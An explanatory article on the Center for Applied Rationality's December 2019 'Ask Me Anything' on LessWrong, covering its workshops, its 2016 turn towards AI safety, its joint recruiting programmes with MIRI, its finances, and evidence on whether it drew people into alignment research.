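# The Center for Applied Rationality's 2019 "Ask Me Anything" and its role in AI safety

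## What was CFAR, and why did it invite questions in 2019?

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches thinking skills at residential workshops. In December 2019 its co-founder Anna Salamon and several colleagues held an "Ask Me Anything" (AMA), an online session where anyone can ask questions, on the forum LessWrong. Readers asked what CFAR was for, whether its teaching worked and why so many of its early staff had left. They also asked about artificial intelligence. By then about half of CFAR's workshop output went to recruiting and training people for technical research on AI safety, which most people would not expect from its name.

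### LessWrong, the Sequences and MIRI

CFAR grew out of a small community that met through the online forum LessWrong and whose members often call themselves rationalists. By "rationality" they mean roughly what one participant in the AMA defined it as: the ability to form true beliefs in order to better achieve one's goals. The forum's founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist, published in the late 2000s. A central idea of the essays is that good reasoning has laws, as mechanics does, and that many of them come from probability theory. For example, if someone thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and then sees evidence that is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, they should become 80% confident in the claim, regardless of temperament or eloquence.

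Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk from AI that is smarter than people. It does alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. MIRI and CFAR were separate organisations but overlapped a good deal, most clearly in Salamon, whom MIRI's page *Anna Salamon* lists as director of MIRI and president of CFAR. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, Salamon (2019) wrote that she had worked roughly 25 to 60 hours a week with CFAR since 2012, and that most of her remaining working attention went to MIRI and its technical research. She sat on MIRI's board but was not its employee.

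CFAR's staff were taking questions on LessWrong from a public that knew them well. The forum was also legally part of CFAR, though it had its own funding and management, as CFAR (2019) explained in a note to its accounts.

### From minicamps to paid workshops

CFAR began in January 2012. In the AMA, Salamon named herself, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as founding members to illustrate how different they were from one another. Galef, for instance, had a background in statistics and had done social science research at Columbia and Harvard Business School before turning to journalism and podcasting, according to *Julia Galef*, a short biography from the publisher O'Reilly. Critch later did AI safety research and returned in 2019 as a visiting speaker. By the time of the AMA, Salamon was the only founder still working at CFAR.

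The first events were trial "minicamps" in 2012, and paid workshops followed in 2013. Staff recalled in Salamon's thread that the earliest workshops had worked only for people who already knew the Sequences. By the end of 2013, CFAR was telling donors that newcomers did well too, citing a local politician, a police officer and a Spanish teacher. CFAR had deliberately widened its audience, hoping to reach people for whom Yudkowsky's essays, as written, did not "click".

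Dan Keys, who had been on the staff since June 2012, gave Salamon's readers a rough chronology of what came next. The team first basically understood how to run a workshop in January 2013. In January 2015 it settled on the order of events that CFAR still used in 2019, and the main classes reached something like their later form during 2016. Keys thought anyone who had attended a workshop since 2013 would have a fairly good idea of what one was like in 2019.

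### What happened at a workshop

CFAR's general course, which it called the mainline workshop, lasted four days and was not about AI. Most people heard of it by word of mouth, and CFAR interviewed many of those who applied. Participants stayed together at a venue, took classes in particular techniques and tried these out on problems from their own lives. They had four follow-up calls afterwards. Four days was too short to teach most of the Sequences, but every participant went home with a printed copy of *How to Actually Change Your Mind*, a volume drawn from them.

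Two of CFAR's techniques give a fair idea of what it taught. Double crux is a method for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the main question if it turned out to be false. If they find a question that is a crux for both of them, and they disagree about the answer, they investigate it instead of arguing about the original question. For example, suppose one colleague wants to move the office because she believes the move would shorten most people's commute, and another opposes it because he believes the move would lengthen it. If each would change sides on being proved wrong about the commute, they can stop arguing and look up the travel times.

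The method takes practice. In January 2019 Eli Tyre, a CFAR instructor, led an experimental weekend on it for a dozen of CFAR's volunteer mentors. According to CFAR's spring newsletter, the participants generated disagreements, searched them for cruxes and drilled smaller skills such as paraphrasing the other person and "operationalization", which means restating a vague dispute as something one could check.

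Murphyjitsu, named after Murphy's law and jujitsu, is a technique for improving plans. The planner imagines that the plan has already failed, asks what most likely went wrong, fixes that weak point, and then imagines the failure again. Luke Raskopf, a staff member, gave Salamon's readers an everyday example. While packing for a camping trip, he found himself running through the next day in his head, noticed that he would need his spork, and packed it.

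Participants generally liked the workshops. When CFAR asked people at the July 2019 mainline workshop whether they were glad they had come, their answers averaged 9.6 on a ten-point scale. In a newsletter that summer, CFAR (2019) called this the best response since January 2016. The score shows how participants felt about the four days, but it isn't evidence that they reasoned better a year later.

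### The two programmes about AI

CFAR, which had announced a turn towards AI safety in 2016, ran two other programmes jointly with MIRI for people who might work on alignment. The larger was AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops that started in February 2018. Adam Scholl, a CFAR staff member, wrote in its progress report for 2018 and 2019 that the purpose of AIRCS was to recruit and train programmers for technical alignment research (CFAR, 2019). Most participants were programmers, but mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills also came. Participants did not need any previous interest in AI risk. The instructors were mostly current and former employees of the two organisations.

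About half of the AIRCS curriculum was rationality material like that in CFAR's mainline workshops, and the other half was about the alignment problem. Participants practised thinking through whether AI posed a serious danger and how they would align a system far more capable than its makers. They also discussed how to keep their common sense when the stakes seemed enormous. The curriculum covered work outside MIRI's own approach, including that of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher with a rival research programme. Some people returned for a second or third workshop after months back at their jobs or universities. In summer 2019, CFAR and MIRI held a separate event for AIRCS alumni who wanted to take the material further.

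The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was longer and closer to research. The fifth, in August 2019, brought together 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers for 14 days. According to CFAR, fellows spent part of their time attempting alignment research directly and part on double crux and similar conversational techniques. For some of the time, they chose what to work on based on their own confusions and interests. Christiano and Critch came to talk about their research agendas. Fellows also wrote blog posts to develop their ideas, and some of the posts went up on LessWrong.

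AIRCS and MSFP differed from mainline workshops partly in subject and partly in how participants were selected. A Spanish teacher could be a good mainline participant, whereas AIRCS and MSFP were meant for people who could plausibly do technical research. The funding also differed. MIRI reimbursed CFAR for costs of the two joint programmes, and in late 2019 it owed CFAR about $215,000 for them. CFAR estimated that AIRCS alone took about a third of its staff time over the two years.

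### The session of December 2019

Salamon posted the invitation on 19 December 2019. She promised answers from 10am Pacific time on 20 December until 10am the next day, then added a note that the time was up but some staff would keep replying slowly until about 2 January. The post has 324 comments (LessWrong, 2019), some of them written long after the event. One participant wrote a reply during the session but posted it only later, while trying to build a new organisation.

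Salamon suggested four topics. The first was why CFAR should exist at all, and the second was whether it should have a less general name. The third was how the mainline and AIRCS workshops were related, including why the staff did so much recruitment for alignment research but would not be happy doing only that. The fourth was how the curriculum had changed, how it compared with the Sequences and where it was going. Readers could also ask about anything else, and their questions included one about the light bulbs at CFAR's venue.

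Staff answered as individuals. Salamon said that people speaking for themselves are often more interesting than an institution and can answer more quickly, and she warned that one question might get several conflicting answers. The thread is livelier than an official statement but harder to use, because one employee's answer does not commit CFAR or that employee's colleagues. When someone asked whether CFAR used its own techniques to run itself, four people gave separate accounts.

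The invitation named Salamon, Scholl and Tim Telleen-Lawton, who had become executive director in 2018. Keys, Raskopf and Tyre also took part, although Tyre had been on leave for some months. So did Logan Strohl, a contractor then known as Brienne Yudkowsky, who had helped design CFAR's 2019 instructor training programme. The most active former employee was Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR from October 2015 to October 2018. He cautioned in several replies that current staff should have the last word on anything that had happened since he left.

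Many of the questioners were insiders of another sort. Ben Pace, whose long challenge about CFAR's intellectual standards drew some of the most substantial replies, worked on LessWrong and had been to CFAR events. The thread is missing some complaints against CFAR because a moderator deleted six comments by two people who appeared mainly responsible for barricading its alumni reunion the month before. The moderator banned both from the forum for three months but explicitly declined to judge their allegations.

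### Why then

A fundraiser was the immediate reason CFAR invited questions. Salamon mentioned it at the start of her post and planned further posts until 10 January; Telleen-Lawton (2019), in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser*, later gave 15 January as the closing date. The staff were asking for donations while they answered questions, which is a reason to give their unflattering answers more weight than their flattering ones.

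CFAR needed the money, though not desperately. It had run no fundraiser in 2018, after a controversy that led it to reform its hiring, admissions and conduct policies. Grants had filled part of the gap. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, gave CFAR an unrestricted $150,000 in its *April 2019* round (2019), and an anonymous donor gave another $150,000 on the fund's recommendation.

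CFAR depended on a few such funders for much of its income. Half of the roughly $2.2 million it received in 2018 came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and $800,000 of that went on the down payment for a permanent venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. CFAR spent about $2.6 million that year, some 40% of it on buying and renovating the venue. In 2019 it had taken in about $1.5 million by 1 December, 16% of it from workshops and the rest from grants.

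On that date CFAR estimated its resources at about $1.4 million and expected to spend around $115,000 a month in 2020. This gave it about 12 months of runway, compared with its usual target of 18. Only $650,000 was cash, enough for less than six months at that rate. The rest was grants that had not yet arrived and the money due from MIRI.

CFAR's longer-term problem was losing the support of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker that had given it about $500,000 a year since 2016. That annual sum equaled about a third of what CFAR had received so far in 2019. Open Philanthropy had decided to end its general support and was recommending a final grant of $375,000 for 2020. Without new funders, CFAR expected "major cutbacks" to its budget and plans. It also had considerably fewer staff than in 2017 and 2018, and Scholl wrote that more staff would translate fairly easily into more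 workshops.

CFAR had another reason to invite questions besides money. In the progress report published alongside the AMA, Scholl wrote that CFAR had been "really quite bad at explaining its goals, strategy, and mechanism of impact" to funders, to the wider community of effective altruists (people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money), and to its own staff. Scholl regularly met people who had dealt with CFAR at length and still seriously misunderstood what it was trying to do. Scholl thought the name probably made things worse because it suggested a mission to make the whole population more rational.

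CFAR planned several remedies for 2020. It would publish its workshop handbook, until then reserved for alumni, and look for someone to help Keys gather and analyse data. It would also set up an outside advisory board, for a trial year, to review CFAR's progress and report publicly. The AMA was a quicker and easier way to address the same problem. One reader observed that Scholl's post had basically said "we're bad at explaining it", and asked what CFAR's purpose was.

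## What did CFAR say it was for, and why was AI safety part of it?

### The change of focus in 2016

Until late 2016, CFAR presented itself as roughly cause-neutral, meaning that it taught people to think better and left them to decide what to work on. That December, *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016) announced that CFAR would narrow its focus to the small groups of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential), and to AI safety in particular.

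Salamon broadly accepted the view in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that general artificial intelligence would be an enormous event if anyone invented it. She thought work on AI safety was limited by how well the people doing it could reason, alone and with each other, and CFAR thought it could help with that. Making AI safe is a research problem, and in her view nobody yet had "copyable opinions" that would solve it, so she expected little good from winning more people over, as many who share Bostrom's view try to do. CFAR had in mind researchers and students in machine learning who cared about the problem, effective altruists choosing a career, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to know how thinking works in confusing subjects.

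Her slogan for this was "Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting". Signal-boosting means spreading a message. A Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast as the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. In the comments, Jonah Sinick raised two objections, which apply to the slogan but not to the strategy behind it. The first was that a literal Brier boost would make a forecaster worse, because lower scores are better. The second was that the score treats very small probabilities oddly. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it one chance in a million scores only about 0.02 worse than one who gave it 1%, although the first was far more wrong.

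### The dispute over cause neutrality

Several donors and alumni disliked the change, including some who thought AI safety was very important. Nine days after the announcement, Salamon replied in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety* (2016). A lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the first minicamps posted a detailed objection beneath it.

CFAR's methods were young and still changing, so staff had to judge which ones to keep. The lawyer argued that if their employer had declared AI risk the most important cause, and nearly everyone they worked and socialised with agreed, staff would be tempted to keep the methods that led people to that conclusion, and students would learn a biased selection. Perfect honesty would not fully solve this, because people drawn to AI safety may think in similar ways, and a group made up only of them would miss techniques that people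 who think differently might invent.

The lawyer also thought AI risk was a poor subject for testing a thinking technique. Anyone can look up the global average temperature or count the nuclear warheads that a campaign has secured, but a layperson can't tell whether AI risk has fallen. The lawyer asked how many of the best experts would still be able to accuse CFAR of failing if CFAR had trained them. The lawyer was content for AI workshops to take about half of CFAR's effort, but objected to their taking all of it.

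Another commenter replied that a declared focus had a benefit that a count of workshops would miss. When everyone in a group knows that the others are committed to AI safety, they can make plans that depend on one another, which is harder in a publicly neutral organisation.

In her own reply, Salamon tried to keep the parts of neutrality that people valued. CFAR would give students all the information they would want from their own point of view, even if staff thought some of it was misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion and let their arguments develop, whichever side this helped. As a test, she also proposed that CFAR should do nothing to students that would work less well if the students knew how it worked.

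These promises would protect a student from manipulation. They do much less to address the lawyer's main worry about how staff chose their methods, because a teacher can be completely open with students and still teach a biased selection of methods.

A commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* proposed splitting CFAR in two, with a new organisation for AI and a cause-neutral one that kept the CFAR name. Salamon guessed that there was too little money and staff for a good standalone rationality organisation. She said Julia Galef would start a small spin-off, Convergence, to run double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia. It would have no opinions on AI. Salamon also said that general workshops would continue, partly because an independent rationality community improved the art of rationality and partly because CFAR still needed the fees.

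Salamon admitted in a footnote to *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* that she had handled the question of CFAR's mission badly with Galef and Valentine Smith, who had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation. She blamed this mostly on poor planning, not deviousness.

The new mission was also hard to follow. Readers of *CFAR’s new mission statement (on our website)* (2016) complained of jargon such as "original seeing" and "know the right passwords". One said it was closer to Salamon's personal thoughts on CFAR's identity than to a mission statement.

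### A bridge between common sense and the singularity

In the AMA three years later, a reader was still asking what CFAR was for. Salamon answered that her closest attempt was "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". In CFAR's usage, a singularity scenario is a future in which AI far beyond human ability transforms the world. Staff had been joking for months about adopting the name. One of them explained that only the name was a joke, because it was so long. They were serious about narrowing the gap between what CFAR did and what people thought it did, and would change CFAR's name if they had to.

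The argument behind the name starts from Salamon's view that coming to take such scenarios seriously is typically more disorienting than losing a deeply held childhood religion. In both cases, people make what she called bucket errors, where they accept something true and accidentally accept something else along with it. For example, a person who stops believing that Jehovah explains the fossil record may also conclude that their friends' lives no longer mean anything.

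Salamon thought that much of the trouble singularity scenarios cause people comes from the size of the imagined stakes. Some people are no longer sure they may spend money or time on themselves when all of it could go towards influencing the future. Others wonder whether ordinary moral rules still apply. She described someone who goes to the beach with friends because it is on a to-do list as a way to avoid burnout, and who then hears only "meaningless mouth-noises" unrelated to what matters. The problems of a partner or a taxi driver can come to seem too small to care about.

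The kind of reasoning involved can also confuse people. Arguments about far-off AI are not formal mathematics, academics have mostly not vetted them, and experience gives little feedback on them. Someone who accepts one such argument may wonder whether to take every other unproven idea seriously too. Salamon regarded all of these confusions as mistakes that people could fix.

She argued that an institution would help because newcomers kept running into the same difficulties. CFAR could collect the ideas that had helped earlier people, pass them on, and notice when they turned out to be wrong. She compared this to introducing someone who has just lost their faith to other atheists, who still get up in the morning and care about people. CFAR also wanted to find out how whole teams could take these scenarios seriously and still function. She connected CFAR's purpose to the Sequences by saying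 that the further ahead people have to look, the less they can rely on received wisdom or trial and error, and the more they need explicit reasoning.

Salamon's evidence was her own experience, and she gave no counts. She said that most people who encounter singularity scenarios don't have any particular one of these confusions, but that she had seen each of them, or something close to it, several times. She also said that people often have the confusions at first and then get over them. This makes it hard to credit CFAR when someone recovers after a workshop, since many would have recovered anyway.

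One commenter was still puzzled by some of the items on Salamon's list and asked how CFAR helped people with them, whether Salamon had resolved them herself, and what she had concluded about each. Nobody answered directly, but staff described two relevant methods elsewhere in the thread. One was a rule of thumb that Salamon hoped to write an essay about. She suggested that if adopting a belief makes someone worse at doing good things, they should look for a false belief they adopted along with it, because a more accurate picture of the world should only help.

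The other method came from Adam Scholl, who often met AIRCS participants who asked, for example, whether they should replace their main goal with a list of "ethical" goals they had recently heard about. Scholl would point at a nearby tree and describe it as a member of a biological category, as a mid-sized object, and as an arrangement of particles. Whether the tree is "strong" depends on whether the word refers to its chance of falling over or to its molecular bonds. Similarly, a goal may be good by society's standards, by the person's present preferences, or by the preferences they would have after more thought. Scholl said the conversation often seemed to help, though this is again an instructor's impression.

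Another commenter thought the confusions were less common among people working full time at organisations concerned with such risks. One possible explanation is that these employers select steadier people. Another is that an alarming belief is easier to hold when one's colleagues share it. If the second is right, an ordinary job in the field might do much of what Salamon wanted CFAR to do.

### How the workshops followed from the purpose

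According to Salamon, about half of CFAR's staff workshop-days in the year before the AMA went to AIRCS and MSFP, the two programmes run with MIRI. Mainline workshops, alumni reunions and other events unrelated to AI took about 30% over the previous two years. The figures cover different periods, so they can't be added up to show how CFAR spent a single year. Still, they show that CFAR had ended up close to the even split that the lawyer had been willing to accept in 2016.

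Salamon disliked hearing AIRCS described as outreach or as a way to change people's careers. She thought it did well by those measures, but its main purpose, in her view, was to help people become better oriented and more capable around AI risk, alongside others doing the same. She also used the workshops as "sandboxes", creating small temporary cultures to see which ones let research flourish while people still behaved like normal human beings. She hoped MIRI and other long-lived teams could use the results.

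Effective altruists often asked Salamon why CFAR didn't drop the mainline workshops and run only the AI ones, since those had more chance of helping large numbers of people. She replied that without mainlines CFAR would be like a table without enough legs, liable to work for a while and then fall over. She called teaching CFAR's unusual mental techniques a "tricky and scary thing to do", and said CFAR needed to try them on varied, articulate people who would report when something seemed like a terrible idea or disrupted their lives. If it tested them only on people doing alignment work, it might end up with techniques that suited only that work.

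This is a better answer to the lawyer than the one she gave in 2016, because it is about how methods are selected. It also no longer relies on the fees, which were by then a small part of CFAR's income. But mainline participants were still people who had chosen to apply to CFAR. Salamon wanted more contact with highly productive people of other kinds. She kept imagining workshops for writers and artists, which would show how the techniques changed when they used them, but CFAR had no specific plans for this in 2020.

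CFAR's purpose also affected what it taught. A reader suggested that it had moved towards personal growth and away from skills with objective benchmarks, such as forecasting with explicit probabilities. A staff member agreed that CFAR had mostly stopped teaching forecasting, but said it now emphasised coming up with hypotheses, noticing confusion, communicating subtle intuitions and "not going insane when thinking about x-risk" (existential risk). The staff member would rather make alignment researchers much better at these skills than much better calibrated, meaning that things they called 80% likely would happen about 80% of the time.

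That is far from a slogan about Brier scores, with good reason. A Brier score measures the accuracy of answers to questions somebody has already asked, and in a young field much of the difficulty is in finding the questions. Alyssa Vance had made a similar point in a comment on the 2016 announcement. A friend of hers had proposed founding a country in Antarctica by melting the ice with nuclear power plants. Vance thought the idea was stupid, but the friend came up with a profitable business plan about six months later, and she doubted that most people around CFAR had practised having ideas of that kind. Salamon replied that she would consider it.

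The drawback of the change is that sanity about existential risk, unlike forecasting, has no agreed scoring method. The staff member who defended the shift thought CFAR should perhaps move back somewhat, partly in case its core assumptions were wrong. A colleague added that at least five of the seven core staff had trained their own calibration, and that a skill could be important without fitting into a four-day workshop.

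### MIRI, AI timelines and later workshops

CFAR spent half of its workshop time on joint programmes and was close enough to MIRI that people in the thread discussed merging the two. Much of Salamon's work for MIRI also counted as work for CFAR, such as running AIRCS, helping with MIRI's hiring and helping its researchers when they felt stuck. Her defence of mainlines is the best argument for keeping the organisations apart. CFAR needed the reactions of people with no interest in AI, and a department of MIRI would have found it harder to attract them. In 2016 one participant who had enjoyed a workshop commented on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR's apparent separateness from MIRI was part of the reason for going.

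One reader also asked whether the leaders of CFAR and MIRI privately expected AI very soon. Ben Pace worried about people copying leaders' undisclosed beliefs. Salamon had given a similar warning in 2016 about viewpoints that spread without the reasoning behind them. The discussion also touched on a forecast for 2028 by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind.

CFAR went on to hold workshops in Prague in 2022 and a mini-workshop in June 2025, and Salamon announced new workshops in 2025.

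## Did the workshops bring people into alignment research?

For CFAR's own progress report of December 2019, Adam Scholl counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 (58%) had attended a workshop of some sort. Scholl wrote that workshops seemed to have had "some non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of the 66 careers (23%).

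The 58% figure is weak evidence that the workshops had any effect. People who already worried about AI were probably more likely than most to hear of CFAR and apply, and many of them might have entered the field anyway. Some may have attended after they got the job. In 2018 or 2019, for example, CFAR ran a workshop at FHI for a group that included members of FHI's new Research Scholars Program. In its own count, CFAR also made no claim to have affected the careers of up to 23 of the 38 attendees.

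### The count for AIRCS

Scholl gave separate figures for AIRCS, the workshops for programmers that CFAR ran with MIRI. Since February 2018, 12 graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought AIRCS had played a non-trivial part in nine of these cases. MIRI had hired six graduates. Others had gone to FHI, OpenAI's alignment team and Ought, a nonprofit that tests alignment ideas in practice. Three of the 12 had since left their posts (two internships and one full-time job) and were not working as alignment researchers. Scholl expected more alumni to enter the field later, because similar programmes had often taken a couple of years to have an effect.

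Staff estimated that AIRCS ran about nine workshops a year, with about 15 participants at recent ones. That comes to about 250 places by December 2019, some filled by returning participants. So roughly one place in twenty had led to a technical safety job or internship. That could still be a good result in a field with so few researchers, if these people would not have taken those positions without the workshops.

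It is hard to tell whether they did, partly because Scholl did not define "non-trivial". A footnote promised details soon in a document called "2019 Impact Data", and on 30 December Telleen-Lawton was still telling donors to expect a post about metrics from Dan Keys. The wording may matter a good deal, because CFAR had reported in its newsletter that summer that eight AIRCS alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role. In December, the share for a "non-trivial" role was 75%. The two counts differ in other ways, since the later one included internships and relied on CFAR's judgement of each case. Still, the figure of 15 careers probably overstates somewhat how many the workshops substantially affected.

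A donor would most want to know the programme's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a programmer attends AIRCS in March and joins MIRI in June. CFAR could record the same job however much the workshop contributed. If she would otherwise have stayed at a software company for good, the workshop may have gained the field a whole career. If she would have applied to MIRI that autumn anyway, the field gained a few months of her work, and less still if MIRI would otherwise have filled the post with someone equally good.

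Scholl conceded much of this, writing that even in the clearest cases it was hard to estimate counterfactuals with confidence, because neither CFAR nor the participants could predict well what would have happened if they had never met. Yet the same report gives "counterfactual additional researchers" as an example of CFAR's measurable impact. Scholl's caution seems sounder than that claim. A comparison with similar applicants who did not attend would have helped, although 12 outcomes are too few to support firm conclusions.

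### MIRI's hiring

MIRI was sure that AIRCS was useful. MIRI (2019) told its donors that its hires and job trials typically came from the workshops, which it described as the best way it knew to set promising people on the path to becoming AI researchers and engineers. At the end of 2017 it had set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. By December 2019 its research team had grown by eight, and a ninth person, due in February, would bring it to 20. MIRI counted eight AIRCS workshops in 2019 and planned ten for 2020. Participants paid nothing. MIRI was looking for programmers partly because much of its research at the time used Haskell, a programming language popular with people who like mathematical abstraction.

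MIRI hired six people from AIRCS, a large number relative to its net growth of eight. This doesn't show that the workshops persuaded them to join, because MIRI also sent people to AIRCS who had already applied to work at MIRI. Many new staff would be workshop graduates even if the workshops persuaded no one, since candidates attended before MIRI decided whether to hire them.

Arthur Milchior, a logician from France, was one of these candidates. In early 2019 he saw an appeal by Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, asking software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply. Milchior took an online programming quiz and had two one-hour interviews, in which he made it clear that he had read little of MIRI's work and was not convinced the risk was serious. MIRI invited him to AIRCS and also paid him for a two-day programming task. He wondered why it didn't wait for the result of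 the task before offering him a trip to California.

Milchior was one of about 20 people at his workshop. They learned CFAR techniques such as double crux, heard talks about AI and took part in circling, a group conversation practice in which people report what they feel and notice about one another in the moment. One talk compared the computing power of brains and of evolution with that of present and future computers, and Shlegeris then asked the audience what was wrong with the argument. Milchior thought nothing so complicated would work without a precise plan. He gave a shorter answer because he found this hard to put into words and was still hoping to be hired. He left without knowing what anyone could concretely do about alignment.

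He also found it awkward to be both a participant and a job candidate. Circling seemed to him to require honesty about his feelings in front of people who might be assessing him. Instructors asked participants to practise the techniques on their own problems, but his biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the person helping him with it might help decide whether he got one. He had to fill in a feedback form before he knew the outcome. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI would not go ahead. Even so, Milchior said he had appreciated the event and had written his account mainly for future applicants.

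Shlegeris replied that he had guessed beforehand that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, but thought such a good programmer was worth inviting. He confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. He agreed that the double role was awkward and wished he knew how to handle it better, though he thought he did warn candidates about it. He also believed that Milchior had misunderstood several things people said. Salamon, for instance, denied telling participants not to raise AI safety with people who hadn't asked about it, and said she was only cautious about doing so herself.

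Salamon added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI. She was also pleased when participants went to work elsewhere, came back several times while they learned about the field, or found that it did not suit them. Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell programmer who had joined MIRI, said he had attended perhaps eight or ten of the workshops, partly to learn how to discuss AI risk with other programmers. Another commenter thought that most participants minded the hiring less than Milchior had, but that the same tension was common at rationalist and effective altruist gatherings. MIRI pointed its newsletter readers to both the review and the replies.

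Milchior's account is one person's experience, but Shlegeris's reply shows that AIRCS was a stage in selection. If MIRI had hired Milchior, he would have become an AIRCS graduate with a technical safety job, even though he had applied there before anyone invited him to a workshop. CFAR may have counted people like him among the three of the 12 for whom it claimed no causal role, but its report gives no case details. Selection could be valuable even if the workshops added nobody to the field. Scholl hoped that letting MIRI get to know its candidates would improve the average quality of its hires.

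MIRI's hiring through workshops also raises the 58%, but can't account for all of it. MIRI had about 19 researchers in December 2019. Even if Scholl counted all of them and every one had been to a workshop, 19 of the 47 researchers at the other four places, or 40%, would still have attended one.

### What the funders thought

Open Philanthropy, CFAR's largest regular funder, had been asking about careers for years. In 2016 it made CFAR a two-year grant of $1,035,000. On the grant's page, *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, staff explained that they were mainly interested in workshops as a way of drawing people into effective altruism or strengthening their ties to it. They considered CFAR's management and operations below their usual standard, but believed it had already had some success in attracting talented people to work on AI risk. Their examples included the 2015 summer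 fellows programme (MSFP), which appeared to have found researchers for MIRI, and CFAR's part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks.

Open Philanthropy also saw a risk that CFAR would mostly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning, when the field needed more people who had one. After deciding on the grant but before publishing its reasons, it finished an evaluation of MIRI that substantially lowered its estimate of the value of recruiting for MIRI, though it remained quite unsure. It planned to follow up on several questions, including how many alumni had changed their plans because of CFAR and whether the AI programmes had led to new hires at MIRI.

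Open Philanthropy's next grant renewed its support for CFAR with $1,000,000 over two years. In *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* (2018), the funder noted that CFAR had largely met its targets for organisational improvement, and said it would now judge CFAR primarily on whether it provided adequate evidence that its programmes improved people's career trajectories. Open Philanthropy ended that support two years later but published no reason, so it is unclear whether the evidence had fallen short.

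The Long-Term Future Fund was more favourable, with reservations. Oliver Habryka, who wrote up its 2019 grant to CFAR, disclosed that his work on LessWrong technically made him a CFAR employee. He thought the general workshops had taught the community better standards of reasoning and made some people already working on existential risk much more effective. He also credited the workshops with giving previously passive members of the community strong ties to others in the field. He based these judgments on his own impressions and gave no counts. He doubted that the benefits would continue at the same level, because most of CFAR's founding staff had left and those who remained seemed less excited about the general workshops.

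Habryka expected MIRI to pay for the AIRCS programmer workshops whatever the fund did, although they still needed CFAR to exist and supply instructors. An extra donation to CFAR would therefore have had less effect on AIRCS than on the mainline workshops. If he was right, the 12 jobs and internships, CFAR's clearest results, are a poor guide to what more money would have achieved.

### The survey of 2020

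The best outside evidence comes from a survey Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020 to find out what had led people into "longtermist priority work". The term meant work its staff considered important for the long-run future, such as reducing the risks from AI and engineered pandemics. Open Philanthropy asked advisers in these fields to suggest people with especially promising careers. It invited 242 people, and 217 of them (about 90%) responded. Each respondent received $200 for a questionnaire that probably took around three hours.

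Respondents first described in their own words what had most increased the good they expected to do, and chose up to four factors. They later saw a list of 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. The order matters because people asked directly about an organisation may instead say whether they like it.

Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents, or under 8%, named CFAR among their top factors. The question was open enough for people to answer "my mom" or medical school, so this small share still placed CFAR fourth among the specific influences when every respondent counted equally. Across all its measures, Open Philanthropy put CFAR in a second tier with OpenAI and LessWrong. All three scored near the top on some measures and much lower on others. The first tier included 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and the writings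 of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. When someone named AIRCS or MSFP, the analysts split the credit equally between CFAR and MIRI, as Salamon had recommended.

The result does not rely on CFAR's own judgement about whom it had influenced, but CFAR's leaders were among those who commented on the survey's design. Some of the advisers who suggested respondents worked at organisations on the list. Rose warned in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey mostly captured success stories. Someone whom a workshop had put off the subject would probably not have been invited. Rose also thought that most of the influences recorded in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, so the survey is better evidence about CFAR's earlier workshops than about AIRCS.

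The survey can't confirm or refute the 23% figure, because it covered people in several fields, and being one of the four most important factors in someone's life is a much stricter test than having a non-trivial role in their career. But it does make it hard to dismiss CFAR's reports of its influence entirely. A CFAR workshop was among the main influences on the direction taken by a small group of people whom Open Philanthropy thought unusually promising.

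### How much depended on MIRI

Scholl told donors that CFAR had disproportionately helped MIRI's research, and that those who thought this research had little value should lower their estimate of CFAR accordingly. Neither the progress report nor CFAR's financial overview gave a percentage for MIRI's share of the benefit. If MIRI's six hires were all among the 12 AIRCS graduates with technical posts, half is a reasonable first estimate of MIRI's share of the career benefit from AIRCS. The share is much less clear for CFAR as a whole. Scholl guessed that about half of CFAR's impact came from things other than career changes, such as better reasoning about existential risk and useful friendships.

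CFAR did not depend on MIRI for most of its money. MIRI was not among the main grantmakers CFAR named, and it still owed CFAR costs for the joint programmes equal to about 14% of what CFAR had taken in by December 2019. MIRI also lent researchers to help run AIRCS, which the accounts would not show as income.

MIRI's importance to CFAR had grown quickly. In October 2021 a former CFAR employee recalled that from 2015 to 2018 most of CFAR's programmes and teaching had not served to recruit people for MIRI. CFAR ran MSFP for that purpose, and staff at other workshops looked for people who might suit MIRI. AIRCS began as a mostly separate project that sometimes used CFAR's logistical help, and then became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Another participant in the discussion roughly estimated that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground between 2018 and 2020, which is not far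 from the half of workshop time that went to the AI programmes.

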